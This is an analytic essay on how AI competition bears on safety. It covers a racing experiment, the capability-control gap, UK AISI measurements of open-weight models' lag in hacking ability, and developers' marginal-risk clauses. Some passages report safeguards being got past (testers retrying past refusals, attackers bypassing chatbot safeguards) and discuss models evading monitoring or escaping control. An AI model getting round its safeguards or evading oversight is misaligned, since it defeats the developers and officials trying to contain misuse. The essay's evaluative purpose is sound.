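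Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people take more risks when they are behind. They had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

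The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The title's claim comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.113).

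Players who were ahead weren't always more cautious, either. The same estimates imply that when a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, each step ahead raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe again by about a fifth. The opponent's behaviour predicted a player's choice better than the lead did. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

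The game also left out harm to others, an important feature of the real problem, because a player's Unsafe choices risked only that player's winnings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that trailing developers will be reckless, and somewhat better evidence that people copy a rival who cuts corners. If AI companies behave the same way, officials would learn more about whether competition is weakening safety from how long each company tests its models than from the models' scores.

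### Does a lead give its holder time to be careful?

Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead makes the leader safer. He expects AI systems to speed up AI research so much that developers go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman systems within months. The US might then need to pause for six months to check that it could control them, or move much of its computing power from building better systems to safety research. A two-year lead would give it time to do this, but with a two-month lead, he writes, it would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly race ahead.

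The arithmetic is correct. A country that is 24 months ahead and pauses for six months while its rival continues at the same pace is still 18 months ahead. A country that starts two months ahead and does the same ends up four months behind. But the argument also requires that the leader knows the size of its lead, chooses to use it for safety, and can do so without provoking its rival.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* disputes the first of these requirements. It argues that no country can be confident it is ahead, because it can't be sure what its rivals have developed in secret or stolen, or whether a better score will mean a military advantage. Even for a released model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, estimates of the lag behind US models ranged from two to eight months. A six-month pause would reduce an eight-month US lead to two months, but would eliminate a two-month lead. Aschenbrenner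 himself warns that China could steal the most advanced models, which would wipe out any lead.

A leader might also decide not to slow down. If superintelligence is as decisive as Aschenbrenner believes, a government with a two-year lead has a strong reason to secure victory as soon as possible. He sees this danger in a close race but expects a comfortable leader to be more careful. The racing experiment only slightly supports that expectation.

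Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree most sharply over what the losing side would do. He expects that once the US was clearly going to win, China would accept limits on dangerous technology in return for non-interference and a share of the benefits. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* predicts that a country in that position would see defeat as a threat to its existence and might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to attack a rival's AI systems before the rival gets too far ahead. China would have to accept his deal before acting on those incentives, which would mean trusting a promise that the US would soon be strong enough to break.

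*Against Aschenbrenner* also objects that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous race more likely. Mateusz agrees that a US crash program could provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat. As of early 2025, he had found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party that it was seeking AI for world domination.

How a country gets its lead also matters. It can build better systems faster, which brings the dangerous period forward and leaves less time for safety research. Or it can protect its models from theft and restrict its rival's access to advanced chips, which can lengthen the lead without making its own systems more capable. Aschenbrenner supports both approaches. His argument about safety is a good reason for better security but a much weaker one for speed, because a country that gains six months by rushing and then uses them for a pause may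 be no safer than if it had gone more slowly.

### The gap between capability and control

For several of these risks, the most important gap is between what AI can do and what people can do to control it or defend against it. Sienicki and Sienicki call this the capability–control gap and write it as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the capability of AI systems to cause important effects at time t. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt what those systems do.

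The gap between AI capabilities and our ability to control them can change while the gap between developers stays the same. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. If every developer slowed down equally, their order wouldn't change, but researchers would have more time to improve methods of control. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the same distinction in a formal model. The risk of disaster in the model depends on how far the most advanced system exceeds a safety threshold, while each firm's profits depend on both firms' capabilities.

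The subtraction is harder to justify outside a model. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that capability and control have no common scale, and that converting two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not create one. The choice of units can determine whether the gap appears to be growing. Suppose a capability index rises from 60 to 70 while a control index rises from 50 to 55. The gap grows from 10 to 15. If someone multiplies the control index by three, it rises from 150 to 165 and the gap goes from −90 to −95, so control appears to be pulling further ahead, although the AI systems and their safeguards are the same in both cases.

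Even with a common scale, a growing gap would not prove that control was inadequate, because safeguards might start with a large margin and remain sufficient for some time. A constant gap might also have been unsafe all along. An overall score could hide a fatal weakness, since excellent monitoring of cyberattacks doesn't compensate for a laboratory supplier that sells dangerous materials without checking its buyers.

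Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the formula as a way to organise questions, and they recommend separately assessing each way that control could fail. For example, they ask whether developers change their systems faster than others can assess the changes and respond. This comparison avoids the problem of units because both sides are lengths of time. But a slow response is not necessarily dangerous, since existing restrictions may already cover the change or the developer may delay release.

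In cyber, evaluators could use item response theory to put attack and defence on the same scale. They could run the same simulated attack with and without a security team and treat the team as added difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds in 50% of attempts without the team and 10% with it. Its odds of success fall from 1 to 1/9, so the team adds about 380 points of difficulty on CAISI's scale. A model 380 points more capable would have an even chance against the same team. This figure would show how much further attackers had to advance before the present defences stopped working well. It would apply only to similar networks and would go out of date as defenders improved.

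The same method could work for loss of control, by having models try to evade a developer's monitoring in a closed test environment. It would be far harder to use for biological weapons, where evaluators have to examine the steps separately, for example by testing whether suppliers detect suspicious orders.

The table matches each risk with the results that would be most useful for judging it.

| Risk | Effect of a rival developer's progress | Useful absolute results | Most informative gap |
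| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Small, unless attackers can get and misuse the rival's model more easily | How much the model helps novices and experts; how well its safeguards hold | The help attackers can get against the ability of suppliers and health authorities to stop them |
| Cyberattack | Large if defenders or attackers use the rival's model; small for targets that don't update their software | How often the model completes attacks on realistic networks | Attackers' best model against defenders' tools and skills |
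| Loss of control | None directly, but competition may lead to weaker safeguards | Ability to evade monitoring and shutdown; tendency to try | Each system against its own developer's safeguards |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Large if the group relies on exclusive access; small if it relies on loyal or secretly loyal systems | Whether AI can do the work of soldiers and officials; whether audits find secret loyalties | The group's best system, including unreleased ones, against those available to people who could stop it |
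| Weakened safety under competition | Possibly large, especially if the rival is visibly cutting corners | Time and resources that each developer spends on safety before release | The lead that each developer believes it has or lacks |

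## What does the lag of open models tell those who must prepare for misuse?

A hospital that wants to be ready for AI-run cyberattacks needs to know roughly when criminals will have a model that can carry them out. Estimating this takes an absolute result and a relative one. The absolute result is the date T when some model first showed the dangerous capability. The relative result is the lag L until a model without enforceable safeguards can do the same. In practice that usually means an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and run it out of the developer's sight. Then

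date of wide availability = T + L

and L is the preparation time, the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

Defenders need both numbers to estimate a date. A lag of five months is useful only to someone who knows what the leading models can do, and proof that a leading model can take over a company's network doesn't show whether defenders have weeks or years. Defenders also get less time than L, because someone has to test the leading model, publish the result and persuade people to act on it. They get even less if attackers can bypass the safeguards on closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* mentions a study of terrorist groups bypassing the safeguards on commercial chatbots to plan attacks.

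### UK AISI's estimate for cyber

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first estimate of L for hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when they came out. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks covered skills such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen tasks were at the level of a technical non-expert, and eight at that of an expert with at least ten years' experience. The institute also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the results.

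| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.5 |
| Lag on narrow tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Closest closed model on The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lag on The Last Ones | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |
| Cost of a 100-million-token run (about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 | $1.19 |
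| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

UK AISI summarised the lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag has shrunk much more clearly on the narrow tasks than on the range, where GLM-5.2's lag would have been unremarkable in 2025. V4 Pro's lag on the range must be longer than seven months, because it didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model.

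The institute treats the range as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Still, defenders have to prepare for whole attacks, so the longer lag on the range may be more relevant to them. The 2025 tests were internal and the new figures come from two models, so outsiders can't judge how much of the narrowing depends on which models the institute tested.

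A lag in months also leaves out cost. At advertised prices, $85 pays for one run of Opus 4.5 or about 71 runs of V4 Pro. Extra runs are little use on a range that V4 Pro can't finish, but on tasks that both models always solved, an attacker with a fixed budget could attempt about 45 times as many with V4 Pro. Actual costs may differ, since UK AISI used other companies to host the open-weight models. Safeguards hardly got in the way, since V4 Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks (working out how a program functions from its finished form) but the testers got past this by trying again.

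### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a dangerous capability can reach more and more people while the same few developers remain in front. They write a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computing for training, f_h converts the money into computing operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient, so the same money buys more performance every year. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. There is also a performance effect: every budget buys more performance, so the richest developers reach new capabilities before anyone else.

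Suppose no one can yet train a model with some capability X. As costs fall, a very large investor can do so, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then, the large investor can train far more capable models. Attackers can therefore become steadily more dangerous while their lag behind the largest investors stays the same.

Pilz and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how long a developer with less money would take to match the leader. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every 24 months, and the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together these would halve the cost of a given performance about every 6.5 months. This is close to the rate in their own example, where the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving roughly every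 six months. At the 6.5-month rate, a developer with half the leader's budget would be six and a half months behind, and one with a tenth of it would be about 22 months behind. The rates for image recognition may be very different from those for today's language models, but the calculation shows how a follower could shorten the lag simply by spending more.

An individual attacker doesn't have to wait this long. Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. They later drop that assumption, because a developer that publishes a model's parameters makes the model available to everyone at once. The attacker's wait then depends on how far the best developer willing to publish is behind the frontier, which is why L is a matter of months.

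Pilz and colleagues also expect leaders to extend their advantage by increasing spending faster than others and keeping their algorithms secret. A performance ceiling would reduce that advantage, because followers can catch up once the leader has little left to gain.

They call the preparation time the "critical period" and suggest that leaders use their better models for defence while it lasts, for example to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker model.

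### More time, and earlier access for defenders

Toner calls this preparation time the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues against trying indefinitely to keep dangerous models from spreading. Because a given capability keeps getting cheaper, the authorities would have to watch more and more people and machines, and would still fail. She would rather use the buffer to make society harder to attack.

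Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of new capabilities, which increases L. Evaluators can also forecast dangerous capabilities better, so that preparation starts before T. She thought this point had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

An early start matters most where preparation is slow. A software maker may be able to fix a vulnerability within days of learning about it, but no one can develop a universal flu vaccine in five months. The lag UK AISI reports is only for cyber, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

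Advocates of differential access want developers to give defenders powerful cyber models before others get them. A developer would offer its weaker models to everyone, limit stronger ones to vetted users, and reserve the most dangerous for a few trusted defenders. Choosing the defenders is difficult. Criminals often attack schools and hospitals, but many of these lack the staff to use such a model. Software suppliers and security companies are usually a better choice because their work protects many other organisations. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders followed this approach.

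Early access seems to help those who get it. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said the government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken "weeks or months to find". But restricting access can backfire if it also excludes capable defenders, because attackers will get a comparable open-weight model after a few months anyway, and those defenders will have had no chance to use the closed model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

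### Would the earlier lag have predicted Kimi K3?

The first recorded completion of The Last Ones gives a date for T. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished the range in three of ten attempts. If open-weight models lag by the six to ten months that the institute measured in 2025, the first of them would finish the range between October 2026 and February 2027. With the updated lag of four to seven months, that would happen between early August and early November 2026.

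Kimi K3 finished the range once in ten attempts. It came out a little over three months after Mythos Preview, and its weights were due by 27 July. The 2025 lag would have given a date at least ten weeks after 27 July, and even the updated lag would have given one a week and a half after it.

First completions are a poor way to measure a lag because they depend so much on luck, so this failure may be less serious than it looks. If two equally capable models made ten attempts each and succeeded four times in total, the successes would be split three to one or more unevenly 58% of the time. The April completions therefore can't show whether K3 was worse than Mythos Preview. The average number of steps completed suggests that it was, with K3 at 17 and Mythos Preview at 22. Later figures also put Mythos Preview at six completions in ten attempts.

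Measured by average steps, K3 was much closer to Opus 4.6, which reached step 16. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so K3's lag on this measure was about five months, well within UK AISI's updated range.

The date of the first completion is uncertain too. A model that finishes the range 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Opus 4.6 could have had K3's success rate in February without the institute seeing it succeed. Evaluators would get steadier forecasts if they ran more attempts and dated the capability from when a model reaches a set success rate, such as 30%, instead of from its first success.

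Defenders shouldn't dismiss K3's one success, though. An attacker whose model succeeds 10% of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts, but on a real network the failed attempts might raise an alarm.

### When the leaders jump

UK AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had matched models from before that jump. Followers may need longer than usual to match a jump that comes from much larger investment or from methods the leader keeps secret, and less time if it comes from an idea that is easy to copy.

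The evidence since April is mixed. GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but six to seven months behind the leaders on Barry's broader measure.

OpenAI's models then made another jump. UK AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberate route through it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every attempt that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

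Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes limits to this result. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The testers had also disabled the models' safeguards.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, combined this absolute result with a lag of four to six months and concluded that open-weight models would probably have hacking abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's "during 2027". Counting from Astra's release in September, his lag gives January to March, Barry's gives March to April, and UK AISI's range for 2025 gives March to July. A company whose security upgrade will take a year would finish too late under any of these lags.

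All of these dates are based on the assumption that followers can match a jump from no successes to success in every completed attempt about as fast as they matched smaller advances. No one has evidence for that yet, so Haigh's year-long window is easier to defend than a forecast of a particular month.

Developers can also choose to change the lag. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it planned to release as an open-weight model by 4 November. On the company's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The restrictions would therefore cut the odds of success by more than half, but no outsider has verified the figures. The restricted model also still did better than its predecessor. The effect on L depends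 on other developers too, since attackers can use the most capable unrestricted model that anyone publishes.

Toner raises the worse possibility that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no time to prepare, because no one can recall the downloaded copies.

### Time that defenders don't use

A longer lag helps organisations only if they use the time to prepare. After testing Mythos Preview in April, UK AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs. Haigh's advice in December was similar but more demanding, and called for vulnerabilities to be fixed "within hours, not days". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he acknowledged none of his advice was new.

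Eight months after the first completion of The Last Ones, Haigh still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks unaided, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. This is an official's judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests many organisations had done little to prepare in that time. The NCSC expects a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't.

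An organisation can compare L with the time its preparations would take. If L is five months and replacing an old system takes nine, starting on the day the capability first appears leaves the system exposed for four months. Two more months of lag would halve that exposure, but only for an organisation that uses the time to prepare. If the work takes longer than L, the organisation has to begin before the capability appears or reduce its exposure in the meantime. Haigh advises replacing internet-facing systems that no one can scan, patch or monitor, or taking them offline, and assuming until then that attackers may already be inside them.

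## Should a developer's safeguards depend on what its competitors have released?

The safeguards on a closed model stop fewer attackers once an open-weight model can give the same help, but they still cost money and hinder security researchers and other honest users. Several developers' safety policies therefore allow them to relax their safeguards if a rival offers a similar model with weaker ones.

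They justify this by marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with absolute risk, the total amount of risk. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data on the total. Focusing on marginal risk also directs effort to where safeguards can make a difference. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety policies especially valuable when a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". For example, a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook gives little extra help to someone who already owns the textbook. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats the added risk as minimal when an open-weight model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and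 easy to get.

### Two baselines, two answers

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% in a world without modern AI and 4% with the models already available, and that a new model would raise it to 4.5%. That is half a percentage point above the risk with existing models and 3.5 points above the risk without modern AI. A company that allows an increase of at most one point could release the model if it compares against existing models, but not if it compares against a world without modern AI.

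Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call these the post-AI and pre-AI baselines. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which one they used. A reader told only that a model "adds little risk" therefore can't tell whether it is harmless or merely no worse than its rivals.

Other industries use marginal risk too, but rarely in this way. European transport regulators apply a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. That comparison is fairly safe for trains because a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model usually adds to the models people can already use, so their risks can accumulate. Williams and colleagues add that an airline could hardly persuade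 a regulator to let it lower its safety standards on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

### What the policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies, and Williams and colleagues found explicit or implied comparisons with competitors in at least six. The table shows four of them as they stood then, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

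| Policy | What the comparison triggers | Who judges | Duty to tell the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safeguards may be lower if a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, advised by its internal Safety Advisory Group | Must announce the change and share supporting information |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Security may be lower if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities | Google DeepMind | None in the clause |
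| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Safeguards may be lower if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures | Anthropic | Must acknowledge the overall risk from AI |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | A model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Meta | None in the clause |

OpenAI's clause, which appeared in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has the most conditions. Before lowering any safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has crossed the threshold without comparable protection. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, objected to the clause. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*,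 a May 2026 document about its legal duties, OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework alongside the new document. In August, however, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework, so the clause may change.

Anthropic's clause grew broader. The original 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. From October 2024, the policy required only that another developer be "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic could act on a forecast about a rival's unfinished model. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

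Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, the company would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The 2025 clause applied only if the rival was careless, whereas the new condition can apply even if the rival has excellent safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse this "walk-back on pause commitments".

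Google DeepMind narrowed its comparison with competitors. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, though it still argued that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry takes them. The remaining clause in the table is about protecting the model from theft. This is one of the better uses of a competitor comparison, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download.

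Meta built the comparison into the threshold itself. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and either model would let a terrorist group complete an attack that it couldn't manage alone. Read literally, Meta's test would class neither model as critical because the group could use the other one instead, even though the attack would be impossible if neither model existed. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, so Meta may avoid this result.

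They compare the problem to the case of a worker who spent time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two was enough to cause disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without working in that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions hold all the owners liable regardless, and AI companies could face similar claims. A company that recognised a risk and later weakened its protection would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

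### What a company would need to know about its rivals

To use a clause like OpenAI's properly, a company has to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as the company thinks, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. Companies struggle to establish how dangerous even their own models are. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them.

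An open-weight competing model is the easiest to check, because anyone can run it with its safeguards removed. Even then, the result can depend on the test. GLM-5.3 almost matched Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so Anthropic could have cited this as evidence that releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would add little danger. But GLM-5.3 was further behind on Barry's broader cyber index, which suggests that Mythos Preview still had abilities that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

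Closed rivals are much harder to assess. Their safeguards block the answers that would reveal a dangerous capability. An outsider may not see other protections, such as monitoring of suspicious accounts, and developers keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons. Two companies may use different methods that work equally well, and according to Williams and colleagues, companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which helps, but a company can't count on a careless rival, the kind the clause is meant for, to cooperate.

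OpenAI has acknowledged that it has to make safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company gave an example: it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. If OpenAI doesn't know what standards a closed rival applies, it can't "rigorously confirm" that the rival's safeguards are weaker. At present, it could therefore justifiably invoke its clause only in response to open-weight models and a few unusually well-documented closed ones.

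A company also has a financial reason to overrate a rival's model or underrate the rival's safeguards, since either mistake would let it save money by lowering its own safeguards. The savings can be large. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

### When weaker safeguards would add risk anyway

Even with perfect information about a rival, a company can't assume that matching the rival's safeguards is harmless. For misuse, according to Williams and colleagues, it is harmless only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

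The first two conditions often fail. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, but only 20 of them know that a rival's open-weight model would provide it and have the skill and hardware to run it. If a popular chatbot with the same abilities drops its safeguards, the other 80 can get help too. The rival's release has made the chatbot's safeguards less effective, but they still block most of these people. The third condition can fail because models have different strengths, so an attacker might use one to plan an attack and another to write the code.

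The risk of accidents depends more on how many users a company has than on what its rivals have done. Suppose weaker safeguards on conversations about self-harm lead to one serious injury per million users. A rival with 10 million users would cause 10 injuries by weakening its safeguards. A company with 500 million users would cause 500 more by copying it, the same number it would have caused if the rival had not gone first.

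Loss of control is similar. If one company's system has a 1% chance of escaping control and a second company's system has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. The second system adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the 1 point it would add if the first didn't exist. Williams and colleagues warn that the increase could be larger, because escaped systems might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

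A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, attacks marginal risk as an excuse for unacceptable risk-taking, and compares AI developers to a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The comparison is persuasive against a laboratory that excuses itself by pointing to others, but it doesn't discredit the concept. The existence of a second, equally unsafe laboratory would leave the first one's marginal risk almost unchanged, so if the first calculated that risk honestly, it would still conclude that it should improve its security.

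A competitor's release is therefore a reasonable ground for relaxing some safeguards but not others. A company might let its model explain a hacking technique that every popular model already explains. But it should not reduce its monitoring for models' attempts to escape control just because another company monitors less.

For open-weight models, the comparison can also go out of date after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that further training by users can weaken a model's protections, and it recommends specifying in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. It would also require the most intensive testing and outside audits for any open-weight model that surpasses the best closed models. This is a safer way to use a relative result, because a mistaken comparison can mean too little extra scrutiny but can't remove the ordinary tests.

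### How small increases add up

A limit on marginal risk may fail to limit total risk even if every company applies it honestly. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack starts at 1%, and the rule permits any model that adds no more than one percentage point to the risk from existing models. If each new model adds one point, the rule permits all of them, and the total risk keeps rising.

| Model | Yearly chance of attack after release | Added to the risk from earlier models | Added since before the first model |
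| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2nd | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 5th | 6% | 1 point | 5 points |
| 10th | 11% | 1 point | 10 points |

All ten models pass, and an attack becomes eleven times as likely, even though nobody has broken the rule or lied about a model. The result is the same whether one company released all ten or ten companies released one each, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

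*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such comparisons between successive open-weight releases a "slippery slope" and warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. In the table, risk grows by one point each time. It would grow exponentially if the rule let each model add a percentage of the current risk. At 10% per model, the risk would grow about 2.6-fold over ten models and double roughly every seven.

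The steps may also be too small to detect. A trial would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% success rate and a 6% one. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of AI help for novices had 153 participants in total. A company could honestly report no measurable increase for every model in the table. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists this among the field's unsolved problems, since absolute risk can rise undetected while companies measure marginal risk against inconsistent baselines.

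Expectations about rivals can make the increases larger. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could justify reckless behaviour by expecting its rivals to be reckless. If two companies each lower their safeguards because they expect the other to, both expectations come true, even though neither company might otherwise have lowered its safeguards first. Anthropic's 2025 clause was open to this problem because it covered rivals that had not yet crossed a threshold.

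A commenter on the LessWrong post gave an example in which three developers create a total risk of 89.28%, of which the third adds 2.88 points. The figures work if each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a dangerous system, and the world has a 90% chance of catastrophe once anyone builds one. Any of the three could correctly say that quitting alone would reduce the risk by less than three points. Their three contributions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total. Assessing developers one at a time would leave out the rest, which would disappear only if more than one of them stopped.

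### Would a fixed date, public notice or a ceiling stop this?

A company could compare every model with the tools available on the same past date. The second model in the table would then count as adding two points and exceed the one-point limit. OpenAI already compares models with the tools of 2021 when it decides whether they have reached its High level for biology. This prevents later releases from shifting the threshold, but under its competitor clause, OpenAI could still lower the safeguards required at that level after a rival's release.

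A baseline fixed at a past date becomes harder to use as time passes. Researchers can take AI models away from a control group, but they can't restore the internet of 2021 or make participants forget what they have learned from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate what the risk would be without language models. Such estimates are rough, but they don't rise whenever a competitor releases a model. Loss of control needs no such estimate, because that risk wouldn't exist without AI.

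The fixed date also doesn't limit the combined risk from models that each pose a separate risk. Ten systems, each with an independent 1% chance of escaping control, would all meet a one-percentage-point limit, yet the chance that at least one escapes would be about 9.6%.

Public notice is easy to give and would help outsiders check a company's claims about a rival. OpenAI promises it, but its clause sets no notice period, so an announcement could come on the day the safeguards change. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves. A company could fix both problems by announcing the change a month ahead and giving it an expiry date.

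Public notice of lowered safeguards does little when the threshold itself includes a comparison with competitors' models. If Meta decides that a model isn't unique and therefore isn't critical, it hasn't lowered a safeguard and has no change to announce. It would instead have to publish the comparison, including which rival models it considered. Stelling and colleagues ask companies to do something similar when they revise their policies, because outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakening without a record of the changes and the reasons for them.

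An announcement can also prompt further reductions, because competitors learn from it that another company has weakened its safeguards. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the developer it is responding to, which would prevent two companies with the same promise from lowering their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely. But the least careful developer's safeguards would still determine how far the others could lower theirs. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10 and a rival dropped to 2, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 and keep its promise, provided it judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

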